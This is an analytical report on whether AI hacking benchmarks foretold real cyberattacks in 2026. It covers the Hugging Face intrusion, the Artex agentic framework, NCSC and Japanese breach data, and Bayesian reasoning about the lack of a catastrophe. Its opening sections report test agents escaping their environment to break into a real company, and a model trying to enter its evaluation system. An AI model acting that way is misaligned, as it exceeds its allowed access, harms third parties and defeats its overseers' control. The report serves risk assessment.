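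The main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it with the help of AI agents running on open models, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that the "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", referring to the skills that AISI had measured. As a claim about ability alone, this is hard to dispute. Hugging Face was a real company with a working security team, the models had no access to its source code, and nobody had prepared a route for them to find. OpenAI had good reason to play the event down, and Hugging Face published its own technical account.

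The incident also suggests that a model can fail a test and still do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it took part in breaking into a real company. But the comparison is imperfect because the stronger prototype led the attack and hundreds of agents shared the work.

It is much weaker evidence about what criminals could do, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and some agents had far more computing power for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy. The victim noticed and contained the intrusion, and the damage was far below the NotPetya threshold.

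Many security practitioners attribute the incident to carelessness. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames such failures on faulty test environments that long-established security standards would have prevented, and denies that models outsmarted the people overseeing them. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, which took a week to notice what was happening, but it mostly concerns how the agents got out of the test environment. The agents also got into Hugging Face's systems, which were not part of that environment.

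### What the scores had led people to expect

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI wrote that nobody could easily have predicted the details of the attack, but that benchmarks and expert assessments already implied that a frontier model with its safeguards off could carry out one of this kind.

Several separate tests supported that conclusion. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in taking over a web browser, Mythos once produced an exploit more reliable than the best earlier human attempts. AISI found that both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over simulated company networks, a job it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular saw GPT-5.6 Sol discover new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices while working on the test problems. AISI also described a model that was accidentally given an impossible task and tried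 to get into the system running the evaluation.

Epoch AI wrote its essay knowing the outcome, and warning signs are easy to find in hindsight. But the scores predate the break-in, and they came from organisations that built their tests independently. Someone who had dismissed the scores as inflated would have been more surprised in July than someone who had taken them at face value. The incident therefore supports the capability claim, though it is a single case.

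Epoch AI also explains why little serious harm had been recorded up to that point. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled who could use models with this level of ability, and the downloadable models that outside testers had measured were several months behind. Most of the use was therefore defensive, and Epoch AI thought the net effect on security had probably been good so far. If comparable ability became widely available, Epoch AI expected many more attacks at least as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face. That forecast can be tested once open-weight models catch up.

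In an earlier review of Mythos, from June, Epoch AI addressed the argument that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview without causing a catastrophe. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

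So the two models were probably not equal. Epoch AI gives two reasons why they had seemed equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the quiet launch of GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence about Mythos than the sceptics assumed.

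The review's conclusions about finding flaws are far more tentative than those about exploiting them. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as companies began using Mythos Preview to check their own software. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and with that much more searching, an older model might have produced a jump too. The startup AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos.

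Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is one of the most heavily checked code libraries in the world, and the project had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than those earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is, which saves people time.

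Early users had a similar experience. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that results might depend more on how well people directed the models and checked their output than on fully autonomous hacking. A skilled gang could supply that direction more easily than a beginner could.

### Hazard, frequency and consequence

The second reply to the sceptics predates most of this evidence. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) start from the way engineers assess risk. An assessor identifies a hazard, meaning a particular way something could go wrong, then estimates how often it will happen and how much harm it will do each time.

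The designers of a benchmark choose a hazard, such as a model that writes exploits, and the score gives some evidence of how reliably an attacker could use it. The score doesn't measure whether attackers will want to use it, or what they will do once they are inside a system.

A model with a given benchmark score could lead to very different amounts of damage, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a gang attempts 1,000 attacks a year, succeeds in 2% of them and does $500,000 of damage with each success, for a total of $10 million. A new model could raise its success rate to 6%. If the gang ignores the model, the damage stays at $10 million. If it adopts the model, the damage triples to $30 million. If the model also lets it attempt 10,000 attacks a year, the damage reaches $300 million.

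Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, think attackers adopt a tool only if it lowers their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid existing defences. The harm then depends on who the attackers are, whether the tool allows new kinds of attack, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.

They tried this on a modest hazard, an attacker who asks a chatbot for technical help. They wrote 100 realistic requests, phrased neutrally so the malicious purpose was not obvious, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models agreed to help with 90% to 99% of them. GPT-4 and Claude answered correctly a little over half the time, and Gemini did so a third of the time.

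Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate, even though that finding looks alarming when read as a benchmark result. The help made known techniques quicker to learn, but it didn't greatly reduce costs, allow attacks on a much larger scale or turn a complete novice into a competent intruder.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda support the general point with two cases in which researchers had worried about an ability that attackers barely used. The first is phishing, where they, like Saxe, see no flood of attacks after ChatGPT. An industry group's count of phishing attacks fell sharply in 2023 after a provider of free web addresses shut down. If the supply of addresses mattered that much, writing the emails was probably never what held phishers back. The second is altering images to fool AI vision systems. Researchers had written thousands of papers on this in about a decade, but Lukošiūtė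 and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the field's central mathematical technique to do harm, and people who wanted to fool a camera wore a mask instead.

Like Saxe's argument, this reply implies that a sceptic cannot infer from the absence of a catastrophe that the scores were wrong. The absence also doesn't show that there is no danger, because whatever kept attackers from using the ability could change. But anyone who forecast serious harm directly from a high score skipped two of the three steps, which would have been a mistake even if a catastrophe had followed.

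Still, a period without AI-enabled catastrophes is some evidence about how often attackers were using the new models for ambitious attacks, and with what effect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves reason this way when they use flat phishing counts as evidence that criminals were not adopting the technology in large numbers, although they allow that adoption might be slow.

Their verdict of "moderate" applies to the chatbots of 2024 and does not carry over to the agents of 2026. They said their estimate would rise with developments such as a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training, or freely available tools that automate a ransomware gang's work after it has broken in. Since then, two of the adoption factors, cost and scale, have come to look more favourable to attackers, because successful runs against Zero Energy were cheap and hundreds of agents worked on the Hugging Face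 attack at the same time. Accessibility depends on which models an attacker can get. It is still unclear whether AI helps attackers avoid defences, since Hugging Face caught the intruders.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also set out the best objection to their own view. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so it makes sense to test for many of them and treat a high score as an early warning. They answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow, which is true but doesn't fully meet the objection. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't measure how often houses burn down or how much damage a fire does. A high benchmark score can likewise be a useful warning, but it shouldn't be read as an estimate of the damage.

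### Kapoor and Narayanan between the camps

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread no faster than people and organisations change. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they take a position on hacking between the sceptics and those who think the warnings stand.

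They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that the Hugging Face incident was mainly a security failure. Known methods would have prevented it. But they don't think applying 30-year-old security practices to a new product will be enough, because agents will get harder to control as they improve. Johnson's experts were more confident that familiar controls could largely contain the threat.

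On attacks in general, Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might plausibly tip the balance between attackers and defenders. They also think the evidence that agents could soon make attacks widespread is strong enough to justify acting urgently. They therefore largely agree with the people who issued the warnings about what to do next, though their view of what anyone can claim to know is closer to that of Lukošiūtė and Swanda.

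Their reason for treating hacking as a special case is in an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* A company that adopts AI has to buy products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, which slows the effect on jobs. An attacker doesn't have to do any of this, so AI's slow spread through the economy doesn't mean that attacks will spread slowly too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace for society as a whole. That may be bad for cyber defence, because most defenders are organisations.

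The earlier essay also gives the main historical reason for optimism. Automated programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders ended up benefiting greatly, partly because they have better access to their own systems. But the arrival of the internet went less well, and for a time teenagers could knock major websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

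By September they had also admitted that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a field like hacking while lagging in others. But they see the Hugging Face incident as support for their belief that dangerous abilities appear gradually, because the misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from doing serious harm. This argument is reasonable for agents that escape from a test, but it is less reassuring about attackers who take care to stay hidden.

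### Where the positions part

Few of these writers still dispute that the best models can find and exploit serious flaws when someone asks them to. They disagree about the following points.

1. How far do results carry over to a network whose owners are fighting back? AISI's April test of Mythos couldn't answer this, and Quinn wrote that the jury was still out. The Stanford trial leaves this open, since IT staff let suspicious actions through. At Hugging Face the agents got in and the defenders then stopped them, so both sides can claim the case.

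2. Is ability what attackers lack? Epoch AI thinks limited access to the best models has held attacks back, whereas Saxe thinks most attackers already have methods that work well enough. The two views predict different things once an open-weight model reaches the level of Mythos. Epoch AI expects many more sophisticated attacks, and Saxe a slow rise.

3. Will defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same models? Epoch AI judged in July that defenders were ahead, but at a time when they had most of the access. Kapoor and Narayanan leave the question open, and the answer may differ between a large software company and a rural hospital.

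4. How much evidence should a warning need? For Lukošiūtė and Swanda, a claim about risk has to include how often attackers will use an ability and what it will cost their victims. People who treat benchmarks as an early warning would accept some false alarms in exchange for more time to prepare. No count of incidents can settle this one, because it depends on how the cost of preparing for attacks that never come compares with the cost of being unprepared.

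## Whether attacks have in fact stayed flat, and what the records miss

The sceptical argument holds only if attacks stayed flat while test scores rose. Serious incidents in Britain stayed roughly flat until at least the spring of 2026. In Japan, reports of data breaches were already climbing by the summer and jumped in October.

### The record before September 2026

Britain's NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" cyber incidents in the 12 months to September 2025, or about four a week, up from 89 the year before, according to Kaye in *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, giving the same weekly rate at a conference in 2026. The rate had held relatively steady since October 2025, although hostile governments, rather than criminals, were now behind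 most of the incidents.

These figures are probably the sceptics' best statistical support. The count more than doubled before any model could finish a cyber range, then levelled off while scores rose quickly. But it covers only the most serious incidents, so a rise in smaller attacks would barely affect it. Computer Weekly reported a broader figure from Horne of 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it between January and May 2026. At four a week, there would have been fewer than 90 nationally significant incidents in those months, so many of the 200 must have been less serious. Without a matching figure for 2025, the number can't show a trend.

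Anthropic's own reports describe the best-documented AI attacks of 2025. In August the company disclosed that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign. Anthropic could describe both in detail because the attackers were using its model on its servers. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can't see what they do.

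The way attackers got in also showed signs of changing. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an article from a law firm, cites Verizon's regular study of data breaches. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and this method had overtaken stolen passwords. The hacking tests measure the ability to find and exploit flaws, so one would expect this shift if AI were helping attackers. But the share can rise without an increase in total breaches, and the figure doesn't separate AI-assisted breaches from others.

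Artex, an open-source framework for penetration testing, appeared in July 2026. It is an agentic attack framework, which means it lets an AI model run hacking tools with little human help. The operator sets a goal, and the framework splits it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next, often against many targets at once. Attackers adopted Artex within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The FBI later traced malicious use back to at least August.

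### The weeks when no rise was visible

Attackers had therefore been using Artex for several weeks by 22 September, when Martin, who covers the NCSC for The Record, wrote that no rise in attacks had yet matched the record number of software fixes. Martin reported much the same on 3 November, writing that officials thought the change was accelerating but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

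Three weeks later the NCSC said in a blog post that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Kris B, Ellen T and David Chismon, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). By the agency's dating, the rise began in the same month that Martin first reported that none was visible, and it had been under way for at least a month by the second report.

Both of the earlier sentences are the reporter's own words, so they don't show an official denying a rise that the agency already knew about. Chismon had warned in September that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow, and on 3 November Horne forecast a rise in the coming months. The annual review that Horne was launching couldn't have shown the rise, which began in September 2026, because its opening page says it covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026.

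The earlier and later statements are also about slightly different things. Martin was comparing attacks with software fixes, which had risen enormously. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Attacks could rise markedly and still rise more slowly than fixes. The NCSC's finding was about AI-assisted attacks, which can increase without any change in the total if existing attackers switch to AI tools.

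Even so, the episode shows how quickly claims about the record go out of date. Anyone who argued in early November that attacks had stayed flat was relying on information at least a month old.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency had found organisations in several sectors reporting incidents that involved agentic attack frameworks. According to the agency, the frameworks worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. It attributed these gains in speed and cost largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, which attackers could combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

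But the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their agents used hacking tools that a typical attacker could already get. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So the rise supports the claim that AI makes known attacks cheaper and easier to repeat, but it is not evidence that attackers are using the more inventive skills that the Astra models displayed in Zero Energy.

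### Japan's October

The NCSC published no numbers with its finding, but Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, did publish some. Companies in Japan must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it, and in the autumn the regulator released preliminary statistics on these reports for the first time, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access") gives the monthly figures for unauthorised access.

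| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's and nine times the average for April to June. The increase had begun by September, when the rate was already almost 80% above the spring average. Reports in the spring were also more frequent than in fiscal 2025, when companies filed 1,256, or about 105 a month. A rise was therefore under way in Japan when Martin wrote in September that none had been observed, but the regulator had not yet released the figures that would have shown it.

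The number of attacks probably rose less than the number of reports, because a company and the contractor holding its data may each report the same event to the regulator. The Jiji Press report *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

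Attackers also seem to have moved towards targets of this kind. Jiji Press cites a survey by MM Research Institute that found fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of cloud services for businesses until the summer. The number began to surge in October and reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds.

Greater attention may also have raised the October figure. The regulator issued a public alert about large leaks on 7 October, and by 12 October Japan's ruling party was talking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*). Companies that read the news would have had good reason to search their systems, and the law requires them to report suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones. In 197 of the 830 October reports, the company did not yet know how many people the leak had affected.

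Closer checking is a less convincing explanation for the very large leaks. In the first 16 days of October, companies reported 22 leaks that each affected more than a million people, compared with 19 in the previous six months. The increase is too big to dismiss, even though some of the 22 may be duplicate reports.

Other counts also show a rise, but not of the same size. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives 193 incidents reported in all of October, 138% more than in September. That is far below the regulator's 830 for half the month, and it implies that incidents rose to about 2.4 times their September level, not five times. A Tokyo Shoko Research survey, reported in ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026), found that listed companies and their subsidiaries had already disclosed a record number of leaks and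 losses by the end of October. Japan clearly had a surge in incidents, but it is less clear whether attacks doubled or rose several times over.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to AI. The regulator's table does not cover attackers' methods. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office reported on 26 October that leaks from cyberattacks had risen substantially in 2026, but described the use of AI only as a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The timing and the fact that many companies were breached at about the same time both fit the spread of Artex well. But a gang that found a good way into cloud providers could have produced a similar pattern without AI.

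### Attacks in which investigators found AI tools

Several autumn cases have a firmer link to AI. On 21 October Microsoft announced that a group aligned with the Chinese state, which it calls Storm-0940, had used Artex when it compromised ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service firms. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. They also took over the identities that ConnectWise's applications used to enter customers' systems. The Hacker News reports that in several of the attacks, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud less than three hours after first targeting it.

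CrowdStrike linked Artex to an October campaign by another China-based group, Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine of them. The number of organisations targeted is more than 20 times the number where malware was planted, and official statements often leave unclear which of the two figures they give.

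The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the attack disrupted staff systems for more than 10 days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. The Commission had taken some services offline as a precaution, so part of the disruption came from the response. According to POLITICO, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, identified the attackers' AI tool as Artex. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the attack an "AI-generated cybercampaign" (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*).

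Investigators found no evidence that data covering Commission staff in general had been breached, and knew of no ransom demand. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) said the full extent of the damage was still unclear on 19 November. The attack was the first involving an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

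The FBI followed with an alert about Artex on 13 November. In early December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

The FBI's second warning, on 5 December, covered the whole class of tools. It described campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. Human attackers still direct these campaigns, but the AI agents can rework failed requests and use newly found login details without instructions, according to *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026).

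These warnings are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks are widespread, but they give little indication of how many there are. The FBI named no victims and gave no count. CISA gave no figure beyond "numerous" and did not separate attempts from break-ins.

One of the few public numbers comes from a search for Artex control panels visible on the open internet, which found 8,427 in data collected between 1 June and 24 November. Artex disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. About 90% of the panels first appeared after that date, so copies evidently kept spreading. But researchers and legitimate testers run these panels too, so the number isn't a count of attackers.

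These cases and the Reuters survey of security firms show that the third premise of the sceptical argument is false for the number of attacks. By December 2026, incidents had surged in at least some countries, and AI had a documented role in part of the surge.

### How far the damage is from NotPetya

No incident in this record comes close to NotPetya's cost of about $10 billion. The Commission lost some administrative systems for about 10 days. To match NotPetya, the breaches that began at KARTE would have had to cost the 2,200 affected companies an average of about $4.5 million each. The ConnectWise campaign would have had to cause a similar loss at each of the 2,250 organisations whose accounts the agents tried to enter, and many of those attempts may have failed.

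The Japanese leaks, taken together, are harder to rule out as a catastrophe on cost alone. From April to mid-October they affected about 260 million people, counting people once for each leak that affected them. At an average cost of $38 per person, the total would reach about $10 billion. But that figure combines some 2,000 reports over half a year. The leaks would count as a single catastrophe only if most of them belonged to one campaign or came from one flaw, such as one of the PHP flaws of October 2026. No published evidence shows that they did.

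Losses from stolen data can take months to appear, so estimates for the autumn attacks may still rise substantially. As of 5 December 2026, attacks had surged but had caused no known catastrophe.

### How attacks drop out of the record

Sceptics rely on the record of attacks being reasonably complete. An attack is recorded as AI-assisted only if someone notices it, reports it to someone who keeps count, and recognises that AI was involved, and any of these steps can fail.

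An attacker who copies a company's files and leaves, unlike one who encrypts them, doesn't want the company to know. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks the NCSC had seen caused downtime, while others gave the intruders a foothold for later activity by agents or humans. Such a foothold can go undetected for months. The regulator's table dates Japanese companies' breaches by the month they were reported, not the month of the break-in, so some of October's breaches may have begun in the summer.

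Japan has its figures because the law requires companies to report incidents, but even those figures are incomplete. The regulator's table covers only personal data, so a stolen chip design would not appear in it. It also leaves out government bodies, as well as banks, telecoms companies and others that report through their own ministries. Elsewhere, victims often have more choice about what to make public. The European Commission confirmed the October attack, the best-known AI-assisted attack of the autumn, four weeks after detecting it and only after POLITICO had published the story. Without the leak, the attack might still not be public.

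Recognising that an attacker used AI is usually the hardest step. The frameworks run ordinary hacking tools against known flaws, so their traces can look much like a human's. According to The Hacker News's summary, CISA says attackers use the same tactics on the same vulnerabilities, only faster and against more organisations at once. A single victim sees only the attack on itself. Investigators can sometimes identify a framework from its software or from known internet addresses, and the FBI published 102 addresses with its December warning. Otherwise, investigators may have to rely on a developer such as Anthropic noticing the misuse of its own model.

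In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found strong evidence that criminals and states were using AI in their attacks. It could not establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because it is hard to determine what caused a change. The autumn's events have narrowed this gap in the evidence. Total attacks have now risen in some of the available counts, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of the extra attacks would have happened without AI.

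Better recognition can also make a rise look larger than it is. Suppose investigators recognised a tenth of AI-assisted attacks in August and three tenths in October, because they had learned what Artex looks like. The number of known AI-assisted attacks would triple even if the actual number had stayed the same. Some of the NCSC's "marked rise" could come from this effect, and without numbers an outsider can't tell how much. The effect can't inflate the Japanese figures, because companies report a breach whether or not they know that AI was involved. Those figures are therefore better evidence of a surge, although they show less about what caused it.

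### Noisy tools and quiet ones

The NCSC's description of the frameworks is evidence against a large, unseen wave of AI attacks before the autumn. According to Martin, the agency found the frameworks' activity noisy, meaning easy to detect. An agent that searches exhaustively tries many possible ways in, and most monitoring software will detect this. If thousands of such agents had been attacking well-monitored networks throughout 2025, defenders would probably have noticed well before September 2026.

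This evidence has two limits. First, the NCSC can judge only the attacks it knows about, which would tend to be the noisy ones, so if some attackers had already built a quieter framework, their work would be under-represented in its sample. Second, noisy attacks are easier to catch only if someone is monitoring the system. A bank has staff who watch for alerts at night, but a small council or dental practice may have nobody. The NCSC also warned that the frameworks may not stay easy to detect if their makers start to prioritise stealth.

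It is therefore reasonable to doubt that many AI-run attacks by ordinary criminals went unrecorded in 2025. Skilled, patient attackers could more easily have gone unseen, and they also have the most reason to avoid notice.

### Harms that could stay hidden

Espionage is the easiest kind of harm to miss, because undetected spying does no visible damage and the victim may learn of the loss years later or never. Investigators caught Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda, but both groups were using a publicly available tool that defenders could study. The governments behind them may have other groups with private tools. The public record can't show how many, so a low count of AI-assisted espionage is weak evidence that little is happening.

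Dormant access, where an attacker gets into a system and waits, is even harder to assess. Like the hidden code that James Lewis expected states to plant, it adds almost nothing to the loss figures until the attacker acts.

A mass outage can't stay hidden. When NotPetya struck, customers could see ports and factories stop. But the cause of an outage can be unclear for a time. In November 2026, outages in the United States hit Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The public knew about the disruption immediately but depended on officials to learn whether an attacker was responsible.

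Poor detection can therefore explain only some of the missing harms. It could explain why few AI-assisted thefts appeared in the record before the autumn, and it could hide preparations for a much larger attack. It can't explain why there has been no destructive attack on NotPetya's scale, because people would notice such an attack even if investigators missed AI's part in it.

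## How much a few months without a catastrophe can prove

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and no catastrophe had occurred by early December. Whether that counts against the warnings depends on how likely a catastrophe was in those eight months.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is only partly true. The philosopher Elliott Sober examines it, using examples such as fossils, by asking how probable an observation is under each competing hypothesis. If finding an intermediate fossil would support the idea that two species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must count against the idea, at least slightly. But very few animals become fossils, so an expedition would probably find nothing even if the species were related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had a 2% chance of success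 if they share an ancestor and no chance if they don't. The probability of finding nothing would then be 98% in the first case and 100% in the second, so finding nothing would be very weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

The absence of an event is strong evidence only if the event was likely to have happened by now and someone would have noticed it. A cyber catastrophe would be easy to notice, but it may not have been likely yet. Many ordinary AI-assisted break-ins, however, may have happened without anyone recognising them.

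The Bayes factor measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Someone's odds after the observation should equal their earlier odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a factor of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

### The arithmetic for a catastrophe

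If events happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of no events is exp(−rate × time). At an average of one event a year, the chance of a year without any is exp(−1), or about 37%.

None of the published warnings gives a rate, so the rates here are only illustrative. Suppose a warning implies one catastrophe every two years on average, and a sceptic expects one every 20 years. The probability of none in eight months is 0.72 if the warning is right and 0.97 if the sceptic is. The ratio of these, the Bayes factor, is about 1.35 in the sceptic's favour. Someone who began with even odds should now give the warning a probability of about 43%.

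| Time without a catastrophe | Probability if the rate is 0.5 a year | Probability if the rate is 0.05 a year | Bayes factor for the sceptic | Confidence in the warning, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 47% |
| 8 months | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.35 | 43% |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 29% |
| 5.1 years | 0.08 | 0.77 | 10 | 9% |

The sceptic gains something from every quiet month, but very slowly. It would take about five years to reach a factor of 10.

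A shortcut called the rule of three leads to the same conclusion without assuming any rates in advance. If no events occur in a period, the highest rate compatible with that at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the length of the period, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. For eight months, that is about 4.5 catastrophes a year. Nobody thinks the true rate is anywhere near that high, but the reasons for ruling it out come from earlier decades, not these eight months.

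### Whether the illustrative rates are realistic

The sceptic's rate fits recent history fairly well. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) compiles loss estimates for 24 large cyber events since 1998, each with many victims and at least $800 million in damage in 2025 dollars. Only NotPetya exceeded $10 billion between 2009 and 2025, which is one event in 17 years, or about 0.06 a year.

The higher rate has a rough counterpart in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Halstead and Righetti (2026) explain in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that the worst worms depend on what they call elite exploits, which work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone having to click on anything. In the survey, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually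 good forecasting record) considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write such an exploit within three months, and anyone could download the model, with no safeguards.

Under those conditions, the median expert gave a 41% chance of at least one data-destroying worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. These were about 3.5 and 3 times their baseline estimates for a world where AI stopped improving. A 41% chance over a year corresponds to a rate of about 0.53 a year, close to the illustrative 0.5. The superforecasters' baseline works out to about 5%, close to the sceptic's rate.

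By the experts' figures, eight quiet months after such a release would give a Bayes factor of about 1.3 against the idea that AI had raised the risk. By the superforecasters' figures, it would be less than 1.1. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, so the percentages are rough. They also cover only worms, and a catastrophe could take another form. The larger problem with scoring these forecasts now is that they assume a release that had not clearly happened. When Halstead and Righetti finished their report, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

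### Too little time

The simplest explanation for the lack of a catastrophe is therefore that attackers haven't had enough time. The relevant period is the exposure window, during which attackers have had both a capable model and the means to use it. Counting from the Mythos announcement probably overstates this window, because Anthropic gave that model only to selected organisations. If capable models reached attackers only in September, the window is three months and the Bayes factor falls to 1.12.

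Attackers also need time to turn a model into an attack. If each needs the three months of full-time work that the survey scenario allowed, even a window that opened in April contains only five months in which an attack could have happened, which gives a factor of 1.21. A window that opened in September would have produced almost no evidence yet.

Sceptics can reply that the delay was short in 2017. Hackers leaked the National Security Agency's exploits that April, and the WannaCry and NotPetya worms had both struck by the end of June. Halstead and Righetti call this an unusual natural experiment and use it as their main evidence that a shortage of elite exploits is what usually prevents such worms. If AI had removed that shortage in April 2026, one might have expected a worm by the summer. The comparison counts against the strongest claims about Mythos-class models in the wrong hands. It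 counts less against milder claims, because the attackers of 2017 received a finished exploit, whereas someone with a capable model still has to find a suitable flaw and build an exploit for it.

The Poisson formula also assumes that the risk is steady over time, which may not be true. Halstead and Righetti expect a release of stronger models to raise the danger mainly in the short term, which they put at two weeks to three months. AI helps attackers find flaws and helps software makers write fixes, but it does less to speed up how quickly users install those fixes. If they are right, the first quiet months after a wide release would be stronger evidence than the table suggests, and later months would be weaker evidence. The opposite would be true if attackers took a year or two to learn how to use the models well.

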